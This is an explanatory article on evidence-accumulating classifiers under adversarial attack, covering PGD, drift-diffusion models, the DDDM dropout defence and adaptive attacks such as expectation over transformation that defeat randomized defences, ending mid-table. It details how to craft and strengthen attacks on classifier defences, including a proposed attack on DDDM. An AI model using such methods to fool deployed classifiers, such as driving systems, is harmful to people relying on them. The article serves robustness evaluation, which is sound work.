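# Accuracy and response time in step-by-step classifiers under adversarial attack

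## What is a step-by-step classifier, and what can an attack do to it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a photograph "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". Most neural-network classifiers answer after a single forward pass, which is one complete run of the network on the input, and they spend the same computation on easy and hard inputs. A step-by-step classifier gathers evidence over time until its stopping rule ends the process, which happens when the evidence for one class reaches a decision threshold. Its response time, the time from input to answer, therefore varies between inputs. Researchers measure it in seconds or use a stand-in such as the number of forward passes.

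Psychologists have related the accuracy of people's choices to the time they take since 1911, when Henmon asked subjects to judge which of two lines was longer (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*). This relationship also matters for machine learning security. An attacker can make an ordinary classifier fail with a change to the input that nobody would notice, and a classifier that takes longer over a doubtful input might be harder to fool.

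### Attacks and how researchers measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually small and bounded, that an attacker has chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007 each, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The changed photograph looks the same to a human. OpenAI describes the change as calculated to make the image register as a gibbon, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* reports that the classifier went from 60% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon".

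A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that makes the answer worse. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a small ε is enough to change the answer. A simple classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another, and with weights of equal size they typically shift the sum by only ε × m × √n. For an image of 150,000 numbers, the attacker's change therefore moves the sum about 390 times as far as a random one.

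Their experiments on handwritten digits fit this account. One network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size made little difference (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise), while adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, lowered the figure to 17.9%. Whether changes cancel or add up matters just as much when a classifier accumulates evidence over time.

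A stronger attack repeats the calculation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the original input, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, pulls the result back inside the permitted range if it has strayed outside, and then recomputes the gradient:

next x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

Here α is the step size and Π pulls x back within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around single images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

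Any such attack assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and how much computation or how many tries the attacker has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as does the official taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker's capability is commonly defined by a cap on how much any single pixel can change. A white-box attacker has access to the classifier's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the attacker's computational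 effort as a separate item. The cap on pixel changes is artificial, since a real attacker may prefer a large sticker to an invisible change. Carlini and colleagues concede this but argue that a classifier that fails under the cap will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Researchers then report clean accuracy, the share of right answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, the share on inputs altered by a stated attack. In the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 87.3%. With pixel changes of up to 8 on a scale of 255, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. It was 64.2% against a black-box attack, in which the attacker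 had to prepare the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the network. Later models have scored higher. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a model from 2019 at 59.53% for the same limit on pixel changes, under a set of attacks called AutoAttack, and other models have since passed that figure.

A network's robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to measure it, and each measurement is an upper limit because a stronger attack could lower it. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a defended network with 75.66% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but less than 10% under an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

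### Adding up evidence until one class leads

The mathematics of when to stop observing dates from the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and, independently, Alan Turing worked on how to decide between two hypotheses without making more observations than necessary. For example, an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods wants to test as few items as possible. Wald's solution was the sequential probability ratio test. For each observation, the inspector calculates its probability under each hypothesis, divides the first by the second, and takes the logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the observation favours the first hypothesis and negative when it favours the second. The inspector keeps a running total of these ratios and stops when it reaches an upper or lower threshold.

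Suppose that a driving system must tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, a confusion that attackers have produced, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The sign is a stop sign. The classifier takes independent noisy readings of it, each of which favours the right class with probability p. It stops when one class leads the other by k readings, which is Wald's test in its simplest form. If the designers expect p = 0.8, each reading multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the class it supports, so a lead of 4 readings means odds of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1.

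The error rate follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of readings that ends with the right class k ahead, and reverse every reading in it. The result is an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong class k ahead. The original contains k more right readings than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. That holds for every sequence, and therefore

error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

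For the response time one needs Wald's identity: the average total at the end equals the average number of readings times the average contribution of one reading. The lead at the end is +k with probability (1 − error) and −k otherwise, which averages k(1 − 2 × error). One reading adds on average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Hence

mean number of readings = k(1 − 2 × error) / (2p − 1)

With k = 4 and p = 0.8, the classifier errs in 0.4% of cases, compared with 20% for a single reading, and needs 6.6 readings on average. A majority vote with a fixed number of readings would need about 15 to match that error rate, so the stopping rule cuts the average number of readings by more than half.

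Now let an attacker alter the sign, or the image of it, so that p falls. The table gives the results for two thresholds.

| p | Error from one reading | Error, k = 4 | Mean readings, k = 4 | Error, k = 12 | Mean readings, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no attack) | 20% | 0.4% | 6.6 | under 0.001% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 16.5% | 13.4 | 0.8% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 16 | 50% | 144 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 83.5% | 13.4 | 99.2% | 59 |

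An attack that lowers p to 0.6 makes the readings less reliable, but they are still right more often than wrong. The classifier with k = 4 takes twice as long and is wrong in about one case in six. Raising k to 12 removes nearly all of the added errors, but the classifier then needs 59 readings under attack, and 20 instead of 6.6 when there is no attack. If an attack lowers p to 0.4, the readings are wrong more often than right, so every increase in k makes the classifier more likely to be wrong. It would do best to answer after one reading, with a 60% chance of error.

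### Drift, noise and two bounds

Psychologists soon took Wald's test as a model of how people choose. In a 1958 experiment that Heitz describes, Becker showed people cards one at a time, each bearing the letter P or Q. They could see as many cards as they wished before saying which of several known mixtures the cards came from. Their behaviour roughly matched Wald's predictions. Two years later Stone published a similar formal model of choice, a random walk between two thresholds.

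If the readings become very frequent and each contributes very little, the random walk turns into the drift-diffusion model. Strzalecki (2023), in *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, writes the accumulated evidence at time t as

evidence = δt + σB(t)

The number δ is the drift, the average rate at which evidence arrives, with its sign giving the class that it favours. The term σB(t) is the noise: B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random wandering with no preferred direction, and σ sets its strength. The process stops when the evidence reaches +b, where it gives one answer, or −b, where it gives the other. If the right answer lies at +b, then

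accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2δb/σ²))

mean time = (b/δ) · tanh(bδ/σ²)

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero at zero. These are the lead-by-k formulas in continuous form, with b in the place of k and δ in the place of 2p − 1.

A higher threshold makes answers slower and more accurate because the effect of drift grows faster than that of noise. After time t, drift has moved the evidence by δt, while noise has typically moved it by σ√t. In the sign example with p = 0.6, the expected lead after 25 readings is 5, and chance typically moves it by 4.9 either way, so the wrong class is often ahead. After 100 readings, the expected lead is 20 and the typical chance deviation is only 9.8. An early run of misleading readings can easily reach a low threshold but is much less likely to reach a high one, though the evidence also takes longer to get there. With δ and σ both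 equal to 1, doubling b from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88% to 98% and the mean time from 0.76 to 1.93.

Wald's constant threshold is the best rule only under certain conditions, and an attack breaks them. The theorem, as Strzalecki presents it, assumes that the decision-maker knows how strong the evidence is but not its direction. If some inputs are clear and others almost uninformative, it can be better to lower the threshold over time, since a long wait without a result suggests that further waiting is useless. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* describes one such case, worked out by Malhotra, Leslie, Ludwig and Bogacz, in which the best policy after about 40 inconclusive samples is to answer at random. A classifier that meets a mixture of clean and attacked inputs is in a similar position. But lowering the threshold addresses only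 weak evidence. In Wald's model and these variants, the sign of the drift is the right answer by definition, so they can't represent evidence that points, on average, the wrong way.

### When more time helps

More time removes the random part of the error but does not change the average evidence. If that average favours the right class, even slightly, a high enough threshold makes errors arbitrarily rare. But if the attacker has shifted the average to favour the wrong class, the same threshold makes the wrong answer nearly certain. In the sign example, which of these happens depends on whether p is above or below 0.5, and k does not affect p.

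The classifier's own confidence doesn't reveal the attack either. Its designers set the threshold assuming that p = 0.8, so it always stops with computed odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6% confidence. That figure is correct for the clean sign, but the true figure is 83.5% at p = 0.6 and 16.5% at p = 0.4.

Attacked inputs take longer, so response time looks more promising as a warning, but it carries only limited information. Swapping p and 1 − p exchanges the probabilities of each sequence of readings and its mirror image, which has the same length, so p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 produce the same distribution of response times. For any single value of p, slow answers are also exactly as accurate as fast ones.

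Suppose that half of all inputs are clean (p = 0.8) and half are attacked, with k = 4. If the attack lowers p to 0.4, an answer given after 4 readings is right 77% of the time, and one given after 20 readings is right only 24% of the time. If the attack lowers p to 0.6, the figures are 95% and 85%. In both cases, an observer who sees 20 readings go by can infer that there is about a 91% chance the input was attacked. A long response time is a sign of difficulty and could reasonably prompt a system to call for help or slow down, but the observer cannot tell from the delay whether to accept the answer or distrust it.

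### Where the extra evidence comes from

The example assumed a supply of independent readings. An ordinary network gives the same output every time it runs on the same image, so a lead of 4 arrives after 4 runs, with exactly the error of one run. More time helps only if each step adds information, and classifiers get that information in quite different ways. Strzalecki makes the basic distinction for human choices, between information from outside and information from within. For machines, it is useful to divide information from within into two kinds.

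One way to get repeated readings is to use fresh internal randomness. A stochastic classifier draws random numbers when it answers, so the same input can give different outputs, which the classifier adds up. *DDDM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with a dropout-based drift-diffusion model, which switches off random parts of a network at every pass. The repetitions are independent, and the formulas above fit well. Carlini and colleagues accept such randomness as a legitimate secret, provided that the defender draws it anew each time and assumes that the attacker knows its distribution. However, all the readings are of the same altered image, and p is fixed for that image and network. More draws only estimate the network's average output more precisely, so if the attack has made that average favor the wrong class, they make the classifier more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

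Further processing of the same input is a different resource. The classifier uses more inference-time compute, the computation a trained model performs to answer one input, by running additional layers or reasoning steps. Early-exit networks, for example, have several output points and stop at the first one whose confidence is high enough. The later steps compute something that the earlier ones did not, so they can change the average verdict from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Because the steps build on one another and are not independent draws, the lead-by-k formulas cannot predict how fast the error should fall, or whether it should fall at all. Further processing also adds no new information about the world, so if the altered image no longer contains what is needed to tell the classes apart, more steps cannot restore it.

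New observations of the world do add information. Becker's subjects drew another card; a car's camera records another frame, from closer and at a different angle. If the attacker altered only one frame, the next has its original p of 0.8 and the total begins to recover. If the attacker put a sticker on the sign itself, every frame shows the sticker, and the average may stay on the wrong side however many frames the camera records. Successive frames also resemble one another, so ten of them can provide much less information than ten independent readings. But the sticker has to work from every distance and angle at which the camera records the sign, which is harder than fooling the network once.

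## How does adding up noisy predictions protect a network?

Dropout switches off a random share of the units in a network. Engineers normally use it only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on particular units. In the dropout-based drift-diffusion model (DDDM), Chen and colleagues also leave dropout on when the network classifies an input. Each forward pass then uses a different random subset of the units, and its output counts as one piece of evidence about the input.

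Dropout and accumulation protect the network in different ways. An attacker fits a perturbation to the weights of one particular network, and a copy with many units switched off may respond to it quite differently. Dropout can therefore move the average evidence back towards the right class, which accumulation alone never does. But dropout also causes errors, on both clean and attacked inputs, because each copy lacks part of the network. These errors vary from pass to pass, and accumulation removes many of them.

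### From one pass to a decision

DDDM starts by giving every class the same probability. After each pass, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each class by the likelihood of the new output, which is how often the network produces such an output for inputs of that class, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The process stops when one class reaches a probability of 0.99. If none does within 25 passes, the classifier chooses the most probable class. The response time is the number of passes. This procedure extends Wald's test to more than two classes.

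The likelihoods are difficult to estimate by counting, because a network outputs a list of confidences, one for each class, and exactly the same list hardly ever comes up twice. Chen and colleagues solve this by keeping only the ranking of the three labels with the highest confidence. In their example, a pass on a handwritten digit gives a confidence of 0.4 to "4", 0.3 to "3" and 0.15 to "5", which they record as "435". The likelihood of "435" for the digit 4 is then the share of passes on clean training images of 4s that produce this ranking.

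Some invented numbers show how the evidence builds up. Suppose that "435" comes up in 2% of passes on images of 4s, 0.2% on images of 3s, 0.1% each on 5s and 9s, and practically never on other digits. After one pass with this result, the probability of a 4 is 2/2.4, or 83%. The next pass gives "493", which comes up in 3% of passes on 4s, 1% on 9s, and practically never on other digits. The probability of a 4 rises to 98.4%. The third pass gives "435" again, which raises the probability to 99.9%, and the process stops.

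Film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so the ranking contains two labels and each pass amounts to a single vote. The procedure is then almost the same as waiting for one class to lead by k readings, except that votes for the two classes may carry different weights.

Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that the counts come from clean data, because the defender does not need to know about the attack in advance. But the counts are wrong for attacked inputs. Suppose the ranking "945" is 50 times as common for clean 9s as for clean 4s. Each pass that produces "945" then multiplies the odds in favour of 9 by 50. If an attacker has altered a 4 so that most copies of the network produce "945", the ranking is no longer evidence against a 4, but the classifier still multiplies the odds by 50 each time. After two or three passes, it assigns more than 99% probability to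 the wrong digit.

This problem also affects clean inputs, though less severely. The counts pool many images of a class, whereas all the passes for one decision use a single image. If most copies misclassify an untidy 4 as a 9, the passes repeat the same mistake, but the calculation treats each pass as independent evidence. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, DDDM was wrong 10.7% of the time despite its threshold of 0.99. Some of these errors may have been answers forced after 25 passes, which can fall short of the threshold.

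### What dropout gives and what accumulation adds

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), spoken keywords (SpeechCommands) and film reviews (IMDB). Chen and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in training and the same five rates at test time, for 25 pairs in all. For each attacked input, they collected 100 predictions, drew 10 random trials of 25 predictions from them, and applied the stopping rule to each trial.

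They then chose one overall pair of rates for each collection, aiming for high clean accuracy and the best possible defense against all the attacks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these pairs. Because they chose the pairs partly by their results under attack, the figures are probably somewhat too high.

| Collection | Input | Undefended | Dropout alone | Dropout and accumulation |
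|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | 98.1 | 85.9 | 98.2 |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.0 | 36.4 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 89.7 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 5.2 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| SpeechCommands | Clean | 86.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 |
| SpeechCommands | Inaudible change to the sound | 5.2 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| IMDB | Clean | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 1.7 | 22.1 | 86.8 |

On MNIST, where PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, dropout accounts for the first 36.4 points of robust accuracy and accumulation for another 15.3. Accumulation can help even when most single passes are wrong, because with ten classes the right one needs only more evidence than any single rival. Images also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Accumulation settles each attacked digit on the class with the most evidence on average, so the combined 51.7% is roughly the share of attacked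 digits for which dropout kept the correct class ahead on average. More passes would do little for the rest.

Accumulation also improves accuracy on clean digits. The overall setting for MNIST switches off 60% of the units in the dropout layers at test time, which lowers the accuracy of a single pass from 98.1% to 85.9%. Accumulating predictions over repeated passes recovers all of the lost accuracy, which makes this much dropout practical for a defender.

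Accumulation helps more against some attacks than others. Two of the eight attacks on MNIST, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for the smallest change that alters the answer, so they leave the image just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes. Most random copies still classify it correctly. Accumulation raised accuracy from 67.9% to 92.3% under DeepFool and from 85.4% to 97.9% under Carlini–Wagner. The spatial attack shifts the digit by up to 3 pixels and rotates it by up to 30 degrees. Every copy then has to classify the same altered digit, and accumulation raised accuracy only from 30.2% to 36.7%.

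On CIFAR-10, accumulation raised accuracy under PGD by less than one point. Chen and colleagues used VGG16, a much larger network than the one for MNIST, and could not train it with dropout after every layer. They put dropout in the last six convolutional layers, whose internal outputs changed most under attack. They attribute the small gain to six dropout layers not making the copies random enough. Another pass adds little if the copies nearly always give the same prediction.

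This is probably only part of the reason. On clean photographs, dropout lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and accumulation recovered 2.4, so the copies did vary enough for accumulation to work. It seems more likely that many attacked photographs fooled most of the copies, in which case more randomness would help only if it also moved the average. The result for the best pair of dropout rates for PGD alone fits this explanation. With a rate of 0.8 in both training and testing, dropout reached 68.5% and accumulation added nothing.

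The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with the same limit on pixel changes. DDDM's overall setting had 36.8% against 200-step PGD, and its clean accuracy was two points higher. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways, but it gives no reason to prefer DDDM to adversarial training on these images.

The speech network had dropout after only one layer, but this raised accuracy under attack from 5.2% to 68.4%. Presumably the attack depended so closely on the exact network that a small random change usually made it fail. Accumulation added only 2.3 points, and Chen and colleagues again suspect that the network had too few dropout layers. The counting method may also have limited the gain. With 35 keywords there are 39,270 possible rankings of three labels, but the collection has only about 3,000 recordings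 per keyword, so many rankings must be too rare for reliable counts.

The result for film reviews is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. TextBugger, a black-box attack that makes small changes to words, reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.7%. Dropout raised this to 22.1% and accumulation to 86.8%, nearly the clean accuracy. But if votes for the two classes carry about equal weight, accumulation cannot reach 86.8%. The right class would need at least half of a review's votes to win, and when only 22.1% of all votes are right, at most 44.2% of reviews can reach that share.

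The two figures may differ because they measure different things. An attack on a random classifier can end as soon as one pass happens to give a wrong answer. If such accidents were counted as successful attacks in the 22.1% figure, new passes on the same review could still be right most of the time, and accumulating them would give the right answer. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to treat the 65-point gain as typical of accumulation.

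### Response time under attack

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of PGD on MNIST to test whether DDDM takes longer on attacked inputs. They used a network trained without dropout and switched off 80% of the units at test time. The number of passes rose steadily with the size of the perturbation. The undefended network's accuracy fell quickly, and DDDM was more accurate except when the perturbation was close to zero. Dropout without accumulation did much worse than the undefended network against small perturbations, because dropout caused more errors than it prevented.

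In the two-class model, response time falls again once an attack makes the evidence clearly favour the wrong class. Under PGD, response time rose steadily across the range tested, which suggests that for many digits the attack weakened or divided the evidence without creating strong agreement on one wrong answer. A better attack might create that agreement, and the network would then make its errors quickly.

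Chen and colleagues describe their work as "merely proof of the principle" that accumulating evidence can make a network more robust. They suggest adjusting the threshold while the classifier is in use, and combining artificial noise with the natural noise in settings such as automatic driving. They also expect the method to protect against attacks they didn't test. The experiments don't give enough support for this, since none of the attack settings they list averages gradients over many random copies, an obvious step for an attacker who knows about the dropout.

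### Later networks that take time to answer

Most later networks of this kind come from research on human perception. Classic drift-diffusion models reproduce people's speed and accuracy but cannot take images as input, as *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* points out. The newer networks can process images, and their designers judge them mainly by how closely they match human behaviour.

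RTNet is the model most similar to DDDM. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes a network that has probability distributions in place of fixed weights and draws a new set of weights for each pass. RTNet adds up the outputs for each class separately and stops when one total reaches a threshold, so it needs no table of rankings. The researchers compared it with 60 people who identified handwritten digits under two levels of visual noise, sometimes with an emphasis on speed and sometimes on accuracy.

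RTNet took longer on noisier digits, as people did, and its wrong answers were slower than its right ones. An early-exit network in the same comparison gave wrong answers faster than right ones, because most of its errors came from its early output points. A long response time is therefore not a warning sign in every step-by-step classifier. The emphasis on accuracy improved RTNet's results by only 1.0 point on easy digits and 1.2 on difficult ones. These tests used random noise and no attacks. The extra passes also add computation, and a later study, *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, reports that RTNet needs significant computing resources and time even for a single trial.

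Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, instead use random spikes as the source of noise. Their network converts an image into firing rates for artificial neurons, which emit random spikes at those rates. A second network estimates the probability of each class from the spikes so far and stops when its uncertainty falls below a threshold. On MNIST, a stricter threshold made answers slower and more accurate, and a digit that resembled both a 4 and a 7 took much longer than a clear one. The experiments did not measure robustness to attacks. The design probably offers limited protection, since the image fixes the firing rates and extra spikes cannot undo an attack that changes them.

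*RTify* (Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gets its evidence from further processing by a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself at each step. A small added module turns this state into an amount of evidence, adds up the amounts, and stops at a threshold that it learns in training. The designers can fit the stopping times to human reaction times, or they can add a penalty for slow answers to the training objective and let the network learn its own balance between speed and accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tested RTify on patterns of randomly moving dots and on natural images, and compared its response times with those of people. They were studying human decisions, and their comparison provides no evidence about attacks.

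Two more projects compare processing time with human reaction times. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's response time as the area under its curve of uncertainty over time. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), a network's processing time correlates with the time people need to label CIFAR-10 photographs, though only weakly (0.15) among the 60% that people labelled fastest. Neither comparison involves an attacker, and a network that is slow on the same photographs as people can still be easy to fool.

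In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of internal noise protects a network best. They measured how attacks and other changes to an image shift the activity inside a network that classifies pictures of clothing. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation, so that units which an attack moves together also vary together, and retrained the later layers. Against PGD with pixel changes of up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 35% with this structured noise, 9% with equally strong noise that lacked the structure, and 0% with no noise. Against AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, the corresponding figures were 33%, 4% and 0%.

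Noise patterns taken from one white-box attack worked about as well against the others, so the defender does not need to predict the exact attack. Adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy versus 57% under PGD at a limit of 0.1, and Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. They did not add up predictions from repeated passes, and stronger noise reduced clean accuracy. DDDM's results on MNIST suggest that accumulation could recover some of that loss, but testing this would require an experiment with both structured noise and a stopping rule.

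## Does the gain survive an attacker who knows the defence?

When a network switches off random units, a perturbation has to fool the network's average behaviour, which is harder than fooling one particular copy. But an attacker who knows about the defence can estimate that average as the defender does, by running the network many times.

### How randomness can hide a weakness

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which changes from pass to pass in a stochastic classifier. A step that works on one pass may do little on the next, so the attack keeps changing direction and often fails. The measured robust accuracy is then high even if some permitted perturbation would fool the classifier on nearly every pass.

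Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because the attacks used against them relied on misleading gradients, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The causes included randomness and long computation. When a defence runs many steps in succession, the gradient through them can become extremely small or extremely large. Extra processing can therefore make a classifier look robust merely because the attack has no usable gradient.

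The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). Before each step, the attacker computes the gradient on n random draws and takes the average:

average gradient = (gradient on draw 1 + … + gradient on draw n) / n

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so with enough draws the averaged gradient points in the direction that raises the average loss over all the random copies.

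Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 1 across the copies but typically varies by 3 from copy to copy. PGD uses only its sign. A single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 draws 85%, and an average of 40 draws 98%. More draws reduce the noise around the attacker's weak signal, as more readings do for the classifier in the stop-sign example.

Once the attacker has moved the average output to the wrong class, averaging more draws makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose an attack lowers the average confidence in the correct class, out of two, to 0.45, with a typical variation of 0.3 between draws. A classifier that answers after one draw is still right by luck about 43% of the time, but this falls to about 20% after 25 draws and 5% after 100.

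Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine defences, closely resembles dropout. It randomly switches off units in every layer, with probabilities that depend on how active the units are. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each step and repaired a numerical fault in the gradient calculation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with pixel changes of up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if all ten random draws gave a wrong answer, accuracy was below 10%, so a majority vote over those draws would have been wrong on more than 90% of images.

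### Averaging at every step

By 2020 nearly all designers of defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, but many of these attacks were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found stronger attacks on all thirteen defences they studied. Two of the thirteen show where an attacker has to do the averaging.

Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and averages the network's outputs over 15 blends. Its designers ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the finished perturbations, which reduced accuracy to about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends within each step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence. The order matters because each PGD step builds on the last. If noise misdirects every step, each run ends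 in a perturbation that doesn't work, and averaging those perturbations is unlikely to produce one that does.

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its accuracy was 35% under an attack that sampled one random deletion per step, and 15% when the attack sampled 40 per step. For an adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the more than 40% that the same type of network reaches with adversarial training alone. Some of the remaining robustness was genuine, since Tramèr and colleagues could not push the network's accuracy below 10% even after removing the reconstruction step. Training on incomplete images had apparently made its features slightly more robust.

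Averaging at every step can still leave the measured accuracy misleadingly high. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied classifiers that randomly change several copies of an image, for example by blurring, rotating or compressing them, and then average the predictions. They chose from 33 kinds of change and tuned the settings to make the defence as robust as they could. The table gives the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

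| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with 10 draws | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Plain EOT | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Improved attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

Testing with plain EOT alone would have overestimated robust accuracy on Imagenette by more than 64 points. The improved attack changes EOT in three ways. It averages the network's class scores before calculating the loss, which makes the gradient less noisy. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the shortcuts between layers. It also carries over part of the earlier gradients into each new step, so it combines information across steps as well as across draws. All three changes mattered. Without the carry-over, accuracy on Imagenette fell only to 51%, and with the carry-over alone it fell to 23%.

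AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops attacking an image after the classifier gives one wrong answer. That answer may be an accident, as perhaps happened with DDDM's film reviews.

The defence did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept almost 30% accuracy, and plain EOT gave nearly the same figure. But in the same comparison, an adversarially trained network without random changes kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette. When Sitawarin and colleagues also trained their defence on attacked images, its robust accuracy rose to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette.

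### What this means for dropout and accumulation

Chen and colleagues cite stochastic activation pruning as similar to DDDM. They argue that DDDM leaves less room for sophisticated attacks because it draws random numbers at test time and its predictions do not depend on the type of attack. But pruning also draws random numbers at test time, and an attack using ten gradients per step defeated it, which accumulation alone would not have prevented.

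The published settings for PGD against DDDM do not include averaging over dropout draws. In the instructions Chen and colleagues released with their code, the user attacks the network, saves its predictions, and then accumulates them. Neither the settings nor the instructions specify whether dropout was active while PGD computed its gradients. If it was, the noise partly cancelled over the many steps, and the attack was stronger than one noisy gradient suggests. If it was not, PGD attacked the complete network, and its perturbations could fool the random copies only by transferring to them.

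Athalye and colleagues point out that a many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and that the opposite result suggests unusable gradients. The opposite happened with DDDM when it was trained without dropout and tested at a dropout rate of 0.8, though the gap may be only a couple of points. It classified 74.9% of MNIST digits correctly under 40-step PGD, but at most 73.1% under the one-step attack with the same limit, since that was the best result for any pair of dropout rates. PGD was the stronger attack on the undefended network, where it reduced accuracy to 0% and the one-step attack reduced it to 12.1%. Chen and colleagues used this same DDDM network to show that response time rises with the strength of the attack, so a better attack might change that finding too.

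DDDM's 68.5% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, reached with the best dropout rates, is also doubtful. Mądry and colleagues measured only 45.8% at the same limit for an adversarially trained network, whereas DDDM never trained on attacked images. A weak attack is a more likely explanation for the higher figure than real robustness.

A better test would keep dropout on, average the gradients over perhaps 25 passes at each step, and attack the network's average output. DDDM's table of rankings has no gradient, but the attacker can ignore it, because if most of the dropout copies confidently take a 4 for a 9, they will tend to produce the rankings that the table associates with 9s. With 40 steps, this attack requires 1,000 gradient computations per digit, which is little work for a network of that size. DDDM's accuracy figures all come from its designers' own tests, and such an attack could lower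 them considerably. Any remaining gain would come from images for which no permitted perturbation fools the average copy.

### Nine defences that adapt to each input

Other defences use their extra time for optimisation. They alter the input step by step before classifying it, or adjust the network to suit the input. Like other kinds of further processing, this can in principle move the average prediction back to the correct class.

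Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. In the table, "cost" is the time the defended network takes to give one answer, divided by the time the underlying network takes alone. The "reported" figures come from the designers' own evaluations, with one exception explained below.

| What the defence does | Cost | Reported robust accuracy (%) | Re-measured (%) | Underlying network alone (%) |
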